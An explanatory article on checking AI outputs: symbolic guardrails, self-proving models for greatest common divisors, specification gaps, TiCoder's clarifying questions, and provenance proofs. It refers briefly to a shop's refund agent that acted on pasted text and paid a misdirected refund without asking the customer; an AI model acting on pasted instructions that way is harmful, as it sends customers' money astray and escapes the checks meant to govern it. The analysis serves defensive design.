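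A shop doesn't need cryptography to impose such rules on its own agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) recommends symbolic guardrails, which are fixed rules that software enforces outside the model. Training a model to follow rules makes violations less likely but can't rule them out. A few lines of ordinary code could stop any refund above 50 dollars. A cryptographic proof is useful when the payment company needs to know that the shop applied the rule but isn't allowed to see the shop's data.

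Gabbay's proposal does not yet include measurements of the computing resources needed to generate proofs. A certificate would not show that the software translating the rule into a formula is free of bugs, or that the rule was a good one. Gabbay uses the term "specification gap" for the difference between a formal rule and what people require, and writes that it "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone".

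### Models that prove their answers

For some tasks with an exactly defined correct answer, a model can learn to prove that its answer is correct. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues call such models Self-Proving models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). The verifier does not need to know which model produced the answer or how.

Their test case is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Given 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and supplies the numbers 1 and −1 as its proof. The verifier checks two things:

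- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53
- 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor is larger than 53. If the model had answered 51 instead, no proof could have succeeded, because 51 does not divide 212.

More generally, the verifier V may exchange several messages with the model before it accepts or rejects an answer. For a model with parameters θ, the verifiability is

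ver(θ) = Pr[V accepts the model's answer and proof]

for inputs drawn at random from a given distribution. If this probability is β and the soundness error is s, the model answers correctly with probability at least β − s. The verifiability is an average, so the model may fail to prove some answers. Soundness, however, holds for every single input, whatever model supplies the proof. For greatest common divisors, s is zero.

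Amit and colleagues trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters in several ways. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of correct answers with valid proofs. Annotated transcripts also include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the greatest common divisor. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts.

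| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, more than a third of the answers were correct but lacked a valid proof, so a failed proof does not mean the answer is wrong. The last model in the table still gets 1.4% of answers wrong. A proof of inference would verify for those wrong answers too, because the model did compute them, but the divisor check rejects them all.

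This stronger guarantee requires somebody to write a verifier for the task, and current training methods need a separate model for each task. The guarantee also requires a definition of the right answer, which exists in mathematics for greatest common divisors, but mathematics can't define which order a customer meant.

### Verifying against a specification and validating it

Software engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks that a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes what people need. Mandates, policy certificates and divisor checks all verify an action or answer against something someone wrote down earlier.

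*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses a request to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] to show how easily a specification can go wrong. The result could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops any number that appeared twice. A programmer can write a precise specification for either reading, and a computer can prove that a program meets it, but only the user knows which reading she meant.

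Experts can also overlook gaps in a specification. In another of Lahiri's examples, a specification for finding the elements that two lists share required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labeled it strong, even though a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated test found the problem by checking whether the specification rejected altered versions of correct answers. Such tests can improve a specification, but someone must first supply the correct answers.

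Asking the user well-chosen questions can help. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree and asks the user which result she wants. In a study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the same idea would suit the refund agent, which could ask the customer before paying, "Refund 38 dollars for the shoes in order 23?"

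Most tasks have some parts that a machine can check and others that need a person's judgment.

| Task | What a machine can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The amount is within the limit, and the money goes to the card that paid for the order | Whether the customer deserves a refund |
| Purchase | The price is within the budget, and the seller is on a permitted list | Whether the product is a sensible choice |
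| Program | It meets a formal specification for every possible input | Whether the specification describes what the user needs |
| Summary | It is short enough, and every quotation appears in the original | Whether it is fair to the original |

A more detailed rule can move part of a task from the last column to the middle one. A shop could define a deserved refund as one requested within 30 days for an unworn item. A computer can check the date, but a person still has to check whether the shoes have been worn, and the shop has to decide whether 30 days is fair. Even an approximate rule for a fair summary is hard to write, because fairness depends on what the writer left out and who will read it.

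### How much it helps to know which model ran

Provenance is evidence of where an output came from, such as a proof that a particular model produced it. Its supporters can argue that all other knowledge about a model's behavior depends on it, because safety test results, known failures and error rates are specific to one set of weights in one configuration. Without provenance, even an excellent evaluation may describe a different model from the one customers use.

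Provenance also makes it harder to avoid blame. After the misdirected refund, the model provider can show that it ran the agreed model on the shop's input, and the payment company can show that it carried out a genuine request. That leaves the blame with the shop, which let its agent act on pasted text without asking the customer. The shop can't claim that somebody tampered with the model, but it has the exact input and model that failed, so it can reproduce the mistake and test a correction that may protect later customers.

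Provenance could still give people confidence in systems whose behavior nobody has checked. Few customers know what a proof covers, and a label that means "the committed model wrote this" is easy to read as "this is correct". The proof-of-guardrail paper warns of this kind of misplaced trust, and expects most casual users to rely on the community's judgment instead of assessing a guardrail themselves. A dishonest developer could benefit from a label that honest developers have made credible, and a shop could cite a valid proof to dismiss a justified complaint. If buyers treated provenance as a substitute for safety testing, providers would have less reason to pay for the tests.

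This objection is much stronger for a label shown to customers than for a proof given to an auditor who also has the evaluation report. The auditor can check that the report covers the same weights and prompts, and decide whether its tests resemble the case she is investigating. A provider could give customers some of this context by linking each proof to the evaluation and stating what the evaluation did not test. If no evaluation exists, the proof identifies a model whose behavior is largely unknown, which helps in tracing a failure but gives no reason to expect good results. Asking the customer who wanted her 42 dollars back to confirm the order number would have helped her more than any proof about the model.
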